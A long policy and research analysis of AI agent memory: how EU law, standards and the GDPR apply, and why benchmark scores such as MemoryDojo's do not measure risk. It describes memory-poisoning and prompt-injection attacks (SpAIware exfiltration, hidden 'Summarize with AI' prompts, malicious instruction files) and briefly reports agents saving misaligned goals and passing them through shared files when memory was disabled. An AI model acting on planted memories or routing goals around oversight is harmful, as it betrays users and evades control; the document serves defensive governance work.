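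The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *EU AI Act FAQ* quotes guidance that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and mentions a €9 million tender for evaluating their safety. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address "complex or agentic systems" and were open for consultation until June 23, 2026. The Commission's draft appears to treat several agents working towards one high-risk decision as a single system. If so, a memory store that those agents share would also be part of that system.

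Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cooley, this amending law took effect on July 27.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk agents put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption suits software that stays the same between versions better than it suits agents, whose memory can change their behaviour every day without changing their design. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could accumulate years of stored notes without ever coming under Article 15. Adding a memory feature to an existing agent might count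 as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't address that case.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. A system that only assists users, automates tasks or adds convenience no longer qualifies, so a machine's voice assistant that remembers its operator's settings would normally fall outside this route.

### How far the duties reach into memory

The European Commission's *Article 15* applies to several of the failures that researchers have tested, although its general wording does not mention agent memory or retrieval.

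| Memory failure | Closest duty in Article 15 | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email plants a false preference | Resilience against unauthorised third parties, 15(5) | The examples name poisoned training data, not poisoned memory |
| A customer poisons a memory that all customers share | The same duty | Whether someone with a valid account is an unauthorised third party |
| The agent uses an outdated address | Resilience to errors and inconsistencies, 15(4) | How many errors are acceptable |
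| The agent treats its own mistake as a precedent | Control of feedback loops, 15(4) | Whether saving a memory counts as learning |
| An attacker extracts another person's record | Measures against confidentiality attacks, 15(5) | Whether this includes stored memories |
| Information survives deletion | None | The GDPR may apply if the information is about a person |

Paragraph 5 probably covers memory poisoning, even though the attack leaves the training data unchanged. The paragraph sets a broad duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs or use, then gives examples of attacks that protection must address "where appropriate". One example is inputs designed to make a model err, and a poisoned entry becomes part of the model's input when the software retrieves it.

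The rule on feedback loops is harder to interpret. It covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, and requires developers to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. An agent that forwards an invoice, records what it did and later follows that record has a feedback loop. But its model's parameters never change, so a developer could argue that it has not learned. It is also debatable whether a wrong forwarding rule is a "biased" output.

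Article 15(1) may be more useful, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. An agent that passes its tests with an empty memory but makes more mistakes as the memory fills, as the assistants did in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, would have trouble meeting this requirement. To discover the problem, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) would have to test the agent with stored memories, and Article 15 does not say how many.

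Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. Neither requirement specifies a metric. One provider could report a recall score on LongMemEval and another the share of planted emails its agent rejected, and a buyer could not compare the two products.

Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act comes closest to setting a common method, but it places the duty on the Commission, which must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

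Although the duty is imprecise, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can enforce it for systems under its supervision. It can order changes, carry out inspections, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make the company comply.

### What Article 55 asks of the largest models

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities could cause widespread harm across the EU market, for example to public health or security. The article has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

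*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sounds closer to a common test. It requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. But it names no protocols, and the evaluation is meant to find systemic risks. A poisoned preference at one firm would not qualify as a systemic risk. A flaw that let one web page plant instructions in the agents' memories of millions of users might, but the provider would have no duty to evaluate it until it recognised the flaw as a systemic risk.

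The article's cybersecurity duty is also limited to protecting the model and its physical infrastructure, for instance against theft of the model's parameters. A customer's memory store is usually in separate software, often at another company.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, or by convincing the European Commission that another approach is adequate. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies subject to Article 55. The Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not AI systems, but it also asks signatories to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software into which others may integrate the model, a description that fits memory software.

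The code's Appendix 3.2 gives a more practical reason to test with memory. It requires evaluations to match the context in which the model is expected to be used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The examples include changing the software around the model, the tools it can use, and the computing power available for each answer, but they don't include memory. A provider that expects most customers to use memory would struggle to justify testing without it, but the appendix leaves that judgement to the provider.

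### The European standards behind Article 15

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. If a provider follows one, authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law.

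The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Digital Policy Alert reports that their quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026. It governs how a provider organises its work. A company could have an excellent procedure for approving releases and still ship an agent that forwards invoices to strangers, if nobody had tested for that.

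prEN 18282, a draft that supports Article 15(5), is the document most relevant to memory security. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), extends data poisoning to data used in "retrieval processes", so its definition covers more than the examples in the Act. The wording is awkward because it first describes poisoning as an attack on training data and then adds data that the model uses later. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection broadly enough to include instructions hidden in retrieved information. An auditor could therefore use the draft to ask about a poisoned memory store.

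The definition of a confidentiality attack fits memory less well. Its examples involve sensitive information about training data, model parameters or the system's design, and a patient's record in an agent's memory is none of these. The examples are not exhaustive, so a tester could still include the record. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so if a wrong database permission let one customer read another's memories, the provider would probably have to look elsewhere for the relevant requirement.

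The draft does have a clause on testing. The contents list in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria. None mentions memory or retrieval, and the whole clause is about four pages long. By comparison, MemoryDojo used several separate rates to describe one kind of memory attack. The draft also lets providers use other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the change in their technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while methods are immature, but it makes results harder to compare.

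DIN accepted comments on the draft standard prEN 18282 until July 15, 2026. iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives January 12, 2027 as the publication date and lists the document as not harmonised. There may be little chance to add a memory test before then. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a faster procedure that skips the final vote if the consultation goes well and postpones any comments from the consultation to the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, a request for a test across sessions would be postponed to the second edition.

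The standards for the rest of Article 15 are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the robustness standard shows a start date of August 4, 2026, less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as a source of terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, but does not name a test. Internationally, the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI was still under development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

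Auditors may begin assessing agents before they have a common test. The amended AI Act includes codes for the kinds of AI an assessment body is qualified to examine, and one of them, for emerging technologies, mentions "Agentic AI". That code does not specify how to examine an agent's memory.

### What the GDPR asks of stored memories

The GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers information about an identified or identifiable person, in whatever form a company stores it. An agent's note about a customer can be personal data, and so can a summary of that note or a search index entry from which someone could work out what the note said.

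Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the company responsible must collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and keep it no longer than necessary. Saving every conversation in case a detail proves useful would be hard to justify. Saving less can also reduce leaks, as the Workday experiment suggests, but the GDPR sets no rule for how much usefulness a company must give up for a given reduction in risk.

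Article 5 also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A company could fail this requirement if its agent adds a person's new address but leaves the old one active, as in the hypothetical contract case, even if the agent can give the new address when asked. The same problem arises if the agent saves a note that states a user's suspicion about a colleague as fact. The colleague may never learn that the note exists, so the right to have it corrected will often be of little use.

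Under Article 17, people can ask a company to erase their personal data without undue delay, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. Exceptions include data that the law requires the company to keep. The right covers the information, not only the record that first contained it. If Ana asks her clinic's assistant to delete a note about her antidepressant and the right applies, deleting the note but keeping a summary that names the drug would not be enough. Under Article 19, the company must also normally notify anyone it shared the data with that the data has been erased, which could include the operator of another agent that received a copy.

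Someone could also infer the deleted information from records that remain, as in MemCut's example of the firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The GDPR would not necessarily help the user who asked for the deletion, because the right to erasure belongs to the people the data is about. If the wife asked instead, the company would have to decide whether the contract, the filing and the staff list also contained data she had a right to have erased, and it might have good legal reasons to keep all of them. The law therefore does not require zero residual recovery in every case, so testers could not use it as a general legal pass mark.

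Article 32 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring testing. It requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing how well the security measures work. A company that keeps customers' data in a shared agent memory would have a strong reason to check whether one customer can retrieve another's records. The company can choose its own test questions, sample size and acceptable failure rate, though it may have to defend those choices to a regulator.

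The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the changes were still being negotiated when the AI amendments became law, so these duties have not changed.

### Much larger harms in US state laws

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It mainly addresses harms involving mass casualties or around a billion dollars in damage. A misdirected invoice or a leaked diagnosis falls far below that level, although an attack that spread through a widely used memory feature could conceivably reach it. Developers also have to report an incident only after something has gone wrong, so the reports do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

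The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify the safety of AI developers' products. Whether a certificate covered memory would have depended largely on which tests each organisation chose.

### What a safety result can leave out

Even where European law requires an evaluation, the public may not see the results. Article 55 protects the confidentiality of information that authorities obtain under it, including trade secrets. Outsiders rely mostly on security notices and on system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety tests.

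The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its indicator covers how hard developers tried to bring out dangerous capabilities. For example, one developer disclosed that it set flexible limits on how long the model could work in cybersecurity evaluations. This information helps readers judge whether a test underestimated what a model can do, but it does not show whether a planted memory would affect the model a month later. Developers have since replaced the models in the comparison.

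A product's settings also limit what its safety results cover. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it switched memory off because an attacker might use prompt injection to extract stored information. Results for an agent without memory do not show how safe the same agent is with memory on, so readers of a system card need to know which setting the developer tested.

Outside research on commercial products does not fill the gap. Neither Cisco's work on Claude Code nor the small check of ChatGPT and Claude by Pulipaka and colleagues gives a failure rate for a product as a whole. Measuring that rate would require a test that included unsuccessful attacks and followed the saved content into later sessions.

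## Why is a benchmark score not yet a measure of risk?

A benchmark's failure rate describes only what happens once an attack has reached the agent. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluations mostly show what a model can do, and that these results alone are not a measure of risk. Most benchmarks leave out exposure (how often attacks arrive), the consequences of a successful attack, and the safeguards around the agent.

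MemoryDojo illustrates all three gaps. It plants text in every run, so exposure is always 100%. It counts the attacker's goals equally, although one is a $10 transfer and another is an email to an outside address that reads "Hey, how is it going?" Nobody has to approve the agent's payments or messages, though a company might require approval. These choices are sensible for comparing memory systems, but a company cannot get the likelihood or cost of a successful attack from the results alone.

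The information needed to turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk is hard to find. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers disclose little about where and how people use their models, and many safeguards are too new to have a track record. Incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they may favour cases that attract attention over the most common or serious ones. There is also little guidance on how to estimate risk from evaluation results.

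### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed harm

Microsoft (2026) provides some evidence of exposure. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, so a user who clicked for a summary also unknowingly asked the assistant to favour the company in future. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security vendor. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and freely available tools made the buttons easy to add to a website.

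These counts show that companies are trying to plant memories, but they do not give an exposure rate. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not the people who received or clicked them, and does not report how many assistants saved the instruction or later changed a recommendation. It notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of serious harm, such as a small business that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and collapses, are invented. The number of attempts could be higher than the count, since a review of email traffic would miss buttons that people clicked while browsing.

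Secondhand records can distort even these limited figures. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of companies at over 50, but that figure is apparently the number of prompts. Using the entry as exposure data would overstate the number of companies by more than 60%.

Other evidence comes from researchers who attacked systems to show that the attacks were possible. In September 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described a planted memory that made ChatGPT's macOS app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported a similar result with a travel chatbot the researchers had built on Amazon Bedrock. They had left Bedrock's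 guardrails off, and Amazon replied that turning them on provides effective protection. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant saved a fake booking provider from a web page and later recommended it. Each demonstration required only one successful attack, so none of them shows how often the attack would fail.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from researchers. Microsoft's findings fit this claim if "attackers" means criminals rather than marketers.

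But criminals have tried something close to it. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports on more than 34 malicious software packages that planted altered instruction files for AI coding assistants. SOCRadar's *TrapDoor* (2026) says only that the assistants "may ingest" such files. These files resemble memory because an assistant can read them in later sessions, although here the malware writes them directly. The packages themselves also collected passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, so a theft would not prove that the planted files had worked.

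None of these accounts identifies a person or company that lost money or data because an agent acted on a poisoned memory. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. Kasabji notes that an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security software to find, and by the time the agent acts, the user may have forgotten the page that planted the memory.

### Two rates from the same runs

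A company that could estimate its exposure would still have to choose the right benchmark rate. In MemoryDojo's runs with an earlier conversation history, the attack on Memora succeeded in 5.32% of later tasks but at least once in 45.16% of runs. Yang and colleagues ran 31 task sequences with four attacker goals each, for a total of 124 runs and 2,596 later tasks. Both percentages therefore describe the same events, about 138 harmful tasks spread over 56 runs.

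The later-task rate is useful to a user who wants to know how likely the agent is to carry out the attacker's goal in a typical task. It suits harms that add up, such as repeated $10 transfers. A company that wants to know whether one planted item will cause trouble at any point during a longer period of work needs the run-level rate. This rate matters more when a single success does all the harm, such as leaking a diagnosis.

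Converting one rate to the other requires knowing how long the runs were and how the successes were distributed. If every later task had independently carried a 5.32% chance of success, about 59% of runs of these lengths would have contained at least one success. The observed figure was lower because successes clustered, averaging about 2.5 per affected run.

The runs had between 4 and 59 later tasks, averaging 21. An agent in daily use could pass that average in a week, and Bedrock lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days. The share of agents that cause harm at least once could therefore exceed 45% over a year, even if the attack weakens over time.

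### From a benchmark rate to a yearly loss

A simple estimate of the yearly loss from poisoned memories is

$$\text{yearly loss} = E \times n \times r \times (1-s) \times c,$$

where $E$ is the number of poisoned items that reach an agent in a year, $n$ is the number of later tasks after each one, $r$ is the later-task rate, $s$ is the share of harmful tasks that safeguards stop, and $c$ is the average cost of each harmful task that gets through.

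The table applies this to two hypothetical firms that use the same agent with Memora. The average of 21 later tasks and the 5.32% rate come from MemoryDojo. **The exposure rates, the safeguard's success rate and the costs are invented.**

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items that reach an agent in a year (invented) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmful tasks without safeguards | 22 | 1,100 |
| Harmful tasks left if staff stop 80% (invented) | 4.5 | 220 |
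| Average cost of each (invented) | $5,000 | $10 |
| Expected yearly loss | About $22,000 | About $2,200 |

Firm B faces 50 times as many attacks but loses a tenth as much money. Both firms have the same benchmark score, so they could not have used it to tell which had the bigger problem.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk estimates can give a false sense of precision, and this one easily could. Microsoft's figures can't be used to fill in the first row for a real firm. If Firm A's true exposure were ten times higher, its expected loss would be too, so the decimal places in 5.32% are irrelevant. The estimate also assumes that nobody deletes the planted memory after the first incident and that the benchmark rate holds for the firm's own work.

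### What zero successes can rule out

On Letta, the attack did not succeed in any later task in the 124 runs with a history. A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true run-level rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

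Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 124 runs, it gives an upper 95% bound of about 2.4%.

The runs were not independent, though. Yang and colleagues used each of the 31 task sequences, with its own conversation history, for all four goals. If a particular history happened to keep planted text out of Letta's core memory, it might have done so all four times. When results within a sequence have a correlation of $\rho$, the 124 runs carry roughly as much information as

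$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{124}{1+3\rho}$$

independent runs. With no correlation, this is 124. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 50, and the upper bound rises to 6%. If the four results always agreed, there would be only 31 independent observations and the bound would be just under 10%. MemoryDojo does not report the correlation, so 2.4% is the most optimistic of these bounds. Applying the rule to the 2,596 later tasks would give about 0.1%, which is far too low because tasks in the same run share a memory.

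These calculations cover only chance variation under the same test conditions. The agent obeyed the planted text immediately in 13 of the same 124 runs, so Letta's zero applies only to later sessions. Letta also retrieved planted content in about 206 later tasks. Without the history, the agent had acted on roughly a quarter of such retrievals. At that rate, it would have acted on about 53 here. Fewer retrievals therefore cannot fully explain the zero, and MemoryDojo does not establish what else changed.

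### Scoring errors and unrealistic histories

In MemoryDojo's main experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna was both the agent and the judge, and Yang and colleagues do not report having people check its judgements. A $10 transfer to a particular account leaves a clear record, but it is harder to judge whether an answer recommends a hotel positively or whether a memory entry contains a fragment of the planted text. Using one model in both roles could hide mistakes, because a model that misses a disguised instruction when acting as the agent may also miss it when judging.

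Small judging errors have a large effect when the harm is rare. If $t$ is the true rate, $a$ is the share of harmful tasks that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{measured rate} = a\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

If a judge caught 95% of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, a measured rate of 5.32% would mean a true rate of about 3.6%, and roughly a third of the reported successes would be false alarms. These error rates are hypothetical, but false alarms roughly doubled the violation count in the audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. Letta's zero suggests that false alarms about the agent's behaviour were rare in those runs, but it does not show how many successes the scoring missed.

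The histories used in the tests are another source of error. Yang and colleagues built their task sequences from 97 templates and used LongMemEval's simulated conversations. A real company's agent would have a memory full of records about its clients, invoices and payment habits. Those records might crowd out a false forwarding instruction, but if staff often forward invoices to an outside accountant, they might also make the instruction look normal. Without tests on realistic histories, it is hard to say whether the published rates are too high or too low.

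### Attackers who change their approach

A benchmark that uses fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

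Nasr and colleagues did not study memory poisoning specifically, but attackers can likewise learn what gets through a memory filter and change their approach. The tuned text in MemoryDojo tests this only partly, because the agents had no added defences.

A success rate above 90% also does not predict how often everyday attacks will succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how easily. A company that adds a ready-made button to its blog is unlikely to make that effort, so a fixed test may represent its attacks quite well. A thief who wants to redirect payments at one bank has much more reason to adapt. A risk estimate would therefore need a success rate for each kind of attacker and some idea of how common each kind is. The evidence from Microsoft and the demonstrations does not show how common they are.

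### Which system a result describes, and for how long

A benchmark score depends on the whole configuration that the testers used. In MemoryDojo's same-domain runs, the tuned attack on Memora succeeded at least once in 85% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, 67% with GPT-5.6-Luna and 43% with GLM-5.3-Flash. These models also ran with different reasoning settings (off, medium and high, respectively), so a model's name alone doesn't fully describe what was tested. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in prompts or software can shift evaluation results, and that testers may give a model weaker tools or fewer attempts than its users will.

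The application around the model can affect risk just as much. OpenAI added a partial protection against data leaks to ChatGPT's web version in December 2023, but the macOS app that the SpAIware attack targeted launched without an effective one. Test results from the web version would therefore have been a poor guide to the app's risk, even with the same model and the same planted memory.

An agent's memory also changes even when nobody updates the software. In MemoryDojo, a longer history made poisoning less successful. In the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a fuller memory led to more harmful mistakes without any attacker. A test with 48 earlier conversations could therefore overstate the risk an agent faces from poisoning a year later and understate the risk it faces then from ordinary errors.

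Results can become outdated quickly. The planted text that first worked in the SpAIware research stopped working in July 2024, and the researcher found a way around the change. In September, OpenAI closed the route that carried data out of the app, but websites could still plant memories. Microsoft reports that researchers could no longer reproduce some earlier attacks on its assistant. Changes can also make an agent less safe. A false payment preference does little damage in an assistant that only drafts messages, but it becomes dangerous when a company gives that assistant access to the company's bank account.

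It makes sense to treat a benchmark result as out of date when someone changes the model, its settings, the memory software, the tools or the agent's permissions. The same applies when the memory grows well beyond the size the testers used, or when researchers publish a stronger attack. A fixed expiry date would miss most of these changes.

Some change will still go unnoticed between tests, so the result needs a safety margin. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should include margins that allow for later changes, weaknesses in the evaluation and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. For example, if the hypothetical Firm A had decided to accept at most five harmful tasks a year, its estimate of 4.5 would pass, but three more poisoned items in a year would put it over the limit.

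## What would a credible standard have to measure?

A company can set a limit such as five harmful tasks a year only if it trusts the test results and can compare them across products. A standard could make that possible by requiring testers to measure the same things and report them in the same way. The need for a separate memory standard is less obvious, since a poisoned memory causes harm through the same tools as any other attack on an agent.

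### Does memory need separate rules?

A forwarded invoice does the same harm whether the agent took the instruction from its memory or from an email it just opened. A permission rule that lets the agent send invoices only to existing clients would stop both. CaMeL, FIDES and PCAS, three systems that Lin and colleagues describe, similarly limit how much untrusted content can influence an agent's use of tools. A general security test that checks what the agent does would capture this protection, but a test that inspects only the memory store might miss it.

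A standard for memory products could also be too narrow. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Das and colleagues on agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals, which they could save for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals through shared files instead, which a standard limited to memory features would not have covered.

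A standard could also fix its rules too early. Most proposals for provenance assume that memory consists of separate entries, each with a source. MemT-1.0, a 2026 design, updates a matrix of numbers as new information arrives, so it has no entries to label. To correct a fact, an auditor would need evidence that links particular updates to what the system later recalls. Other systems save part of a model's internal calculations for reuse. In one study that Lin and colleagues cite, a model could reach different decisions with the saved calculations than when it reprocessed the same text, and nobody could find the difference by reading the text. Definitions are still changing too. Lin and colleagues clarified their definition of rollback in October 2026.

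General tests usually leave out the problems specific to memory, though. A planted entry can take effect weeks after the agent read it, long after a single-session test has ended. When several people share a memory, a tester who plays only one user cannot tell whether that user's conversations affect anyone else. Ordinary injection tests include nothing like a deletion request. A general standard could cover these problems in an optional section, but testers might then skip it. AMTSO's draft already lets them do this by ranking memory attacks last.

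The best compromise seems to be a general agent standard with a compulsory memory module. The general part would define attackers, tools, permissions and harmful actions. The module would add later sessions, multiple users, deletion and recovery. It would apply to any agent that carries information from one session to the next, whatever the vendor calls this feature. The module should specify results rather than storage formats. For example, a rule that nobody can recover a deleted fact through certain channels can apply to memory stored as a matrix or as a text file.

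MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, may provide some of the groundwork. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that the draft catalogue groups the risks into five domains and grades incidents along a six-stage chain, and that benchmarks are planned for 2027. Spivack and Rosenberger, in *What Gets Measured Gets Governed*, describe a related MLCommons effort to test whether agents disclose sensitive information or handle more data than they need. These privacy tests could supply part of a memory module, but a poisoned memory, such as a false payment instruction, may contain no private information, so the module would need other tests for poisoning.

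### Five requirements in words and symbols

Lin and colleagues' Verifiable Memory Governance (VMG) proposal gives such a module a starting point. The evaluator first declares what counts as the system's memory at time $t$, written $M_t$. This includes any logs, summaries, indexes, snapshots, unfinished plans and cached states that the claim covers. Each entry $m$ has a source, $\mathrm{src}(m)$, a set $\mathrm{scope}(m)$ of principals who may currently use it, a provenance record and a version number.

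*Write authorisation* requires every entry to have a known source and to have passed a permission check when the system saved it, at time $t_w(m)$:

$$\mathrm{WA}(M_t) := \forall m \in M_t,\ \ \mathrm{src}(m) \neq \bot \ \wedge\ \mathrm{auth}_W(\mathrm{src}(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1.$$

The symbol $\bot$ means the source is missing. The proposed metric is the share of injection attempts that pass the check when the attacker adapts to it, with a cap on how many legitimate entries the check may reject. Without the cap, a filter could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The main limit is that the check depends on the quality of its policy. If a company lets its agent save preferences from any authenticated sender, the false invoice preference will pass as long as the attacker uses a genuine email account.

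*Provenance visibility* requires that an authorised auditor can look up where each entry came from, including every earlier version and source that contributed to it:

$$\mathrm{PV}(M_t) := \forall m \in M_t,\ \ \mathrm{Queryable}(m) \wedge \mathrm{LineageComplete}(m).$$

Lin and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of entries that testers can trace to a source event. This measure is easier to satisfy than the formula because a summary of four emails might count as traceable even if the record lists only one of them. Testers therefore need a controlled run in which they know all the sources. An entry can be false even if its record is complete, and the record may reveal private information. Lin and colleagues allow restricted views of the record for people with fewer rights, and the record need not keep the text of deleted sources.

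*Principal-scoped retrieval* requires that a search $R$ by principal $\pi$ return only entries that $\pi$ may use, whatever the query $q$:

$$\mathrm{PS}(M_t):\quad m \in R(q, \pi, M_t)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi \in \mathrm{scope}(m)\quad \text{for every } q,\ \pi \text{ and } m.$$

The metric is the rate at which scripted searches return entries the requester has no right to see. It covers only searches that return stored entries. If the system answers with a new summary of several people's notes, the tester has to check separately whether the requester is allowed to know everything in it. The metric also doesn't cover an assistant that retrieves a patient's record for a legitimate task and then includes it in a letter to the patient's landlord.

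*Rollbackability* requires that the system can restore its memory to an earlier time $t_0$ without undoing later deletions or changes in access:

$$\mathrm{RB}(M_t) := \forall t_0 \in \mathcal{T}_t,\ \ L(\mathrm{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0})).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the set of available recovery points, $L$ selects the live memory that the agent uses, and $P_t$ applies current deletions and access rules to the old memory. Testers would report how accurately the system restores memory, how many recovery points it covers and how long restoration takes. Coverage needs its own figure because a developer could satisfy the formula with a single snapshot from a year ago. A system can also pass by accurately restoring a poisoned snapshot, since the formula compares the restored memory with the old one without testing whether the old one was safe.

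*Verified forgetting* limits how often test questions can recover information after its deletion:

$$\mathrm{VF}_{\varepsilon}(M_t) := \forall X \in \mathcal{X},\ \ \Pr_{q \sim Q_X}\big[\mathrm{Expose}_X(q, F_X(M_t)) = 1\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

$X$ is one of the items to delete, $F_X$ is the deletion, $Q_X$ is the distribution of test questions, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable exposure. The metric is the exposure that testers measure with stated access and questions. The questions should range from direct requests to paraphrases, related topics and longer conversations. Testers must also confirm that the information was recoverable before the deletion, because a system that never saved it would otherwise seem to have forgotten it.

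A system can have low average exposure even if one question always recovers the secret. Suppose a tester asks 20 equally weighted questions, and one recovers the secret every time while the other 19 never do. The average exposure is 5%, so the system passes with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, even though anyone who asks that one question will get the secret.

A system satisfies VMG only if it meets all five requirements at once. Most of them must hold for every entry or every query, and no finite test can prove that, so the metrics are better understood as estimates under stated conditions.

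Lin and colleagues used VMG to compare Mem0 and MemOS from their papers, without testing the software. The Mem0 paper does not specify a dedicated procedure for write authorisation or rollback. The MemOS paper describes provenance, versions, sharing limits and snapshots, which would help a developer meet the requirements. Lin and colleagues disclose that some of them co-wrote the MemOS paper, and acknowledge that someone would still have to test whether those features work.

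### How to fail a system that remembers nothing

A memory that never stores anything satisfies all five formulas. It has no unauthorised or untraceable entries, returns nobody else's records and has nothing to forget. Restoring it to an earlier empty state works perfectly. Lin and colleagues therefore add a minimum-usefulness condition:

$$U_{\mathcal{D}} \ \ge\ u_{\min} \ >\ U_{\mathcal{D}}^{\varnothing}.$$

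$U_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the agent's score on a set of legitimate tasks $\mathcal{D}$, and $U_{\mathcal{D}}^{\varnothing}$ is its score on the same tasks with the relevant memory switched off but the same tools available. The tester must choose the minimum score, $u_{\min}$, in advance, and it must be higher than the score without memory. The tester separately reports how often the system accepts legitimate entries and how often authorised requests succeed.

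The condition works only if the tasks require memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra, 2026) used an automated check to make sure that agents could not complete the tasks without facts from earlier episodes. Agents completed none of the tasks without memory and between 55% and 100% with it. When a fact had changed, agents acted on a correctly retrieved value only 55% of the time, so testers should score completed tasks as well as retrieved facts.

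Even a useful memory system may be no better than a simpler one. *Memory Tax* (2026) compares memory systems with ordinary search over the original conversations. Five short facts contain much less text than five whole conversations, so the comparison adjusts how many items each system retrieves so that the model sees a similar share of each system's stored text. A standard could require this search baseline alongside the no-memory baseline, so that buyers can see whether a complicated memory system is worth its extra risks and costs.

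Testers also need to measure safety and usefulness with the same settings. Otherwise, a vendor could report leaks from a version that rarely uses its memory and task scores from one that uses it freely. HEAMS, a 2026 benchmark by Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, avoids this by testing a single configuration for utility, disclosure, user control and security, with separate tasks for each. Lin and colleagues report that in the disclosure tests, a policy on what the agent could recall reduced leaks but also made the agent share less permitted information. They do not give the size of either change, so it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the loss.

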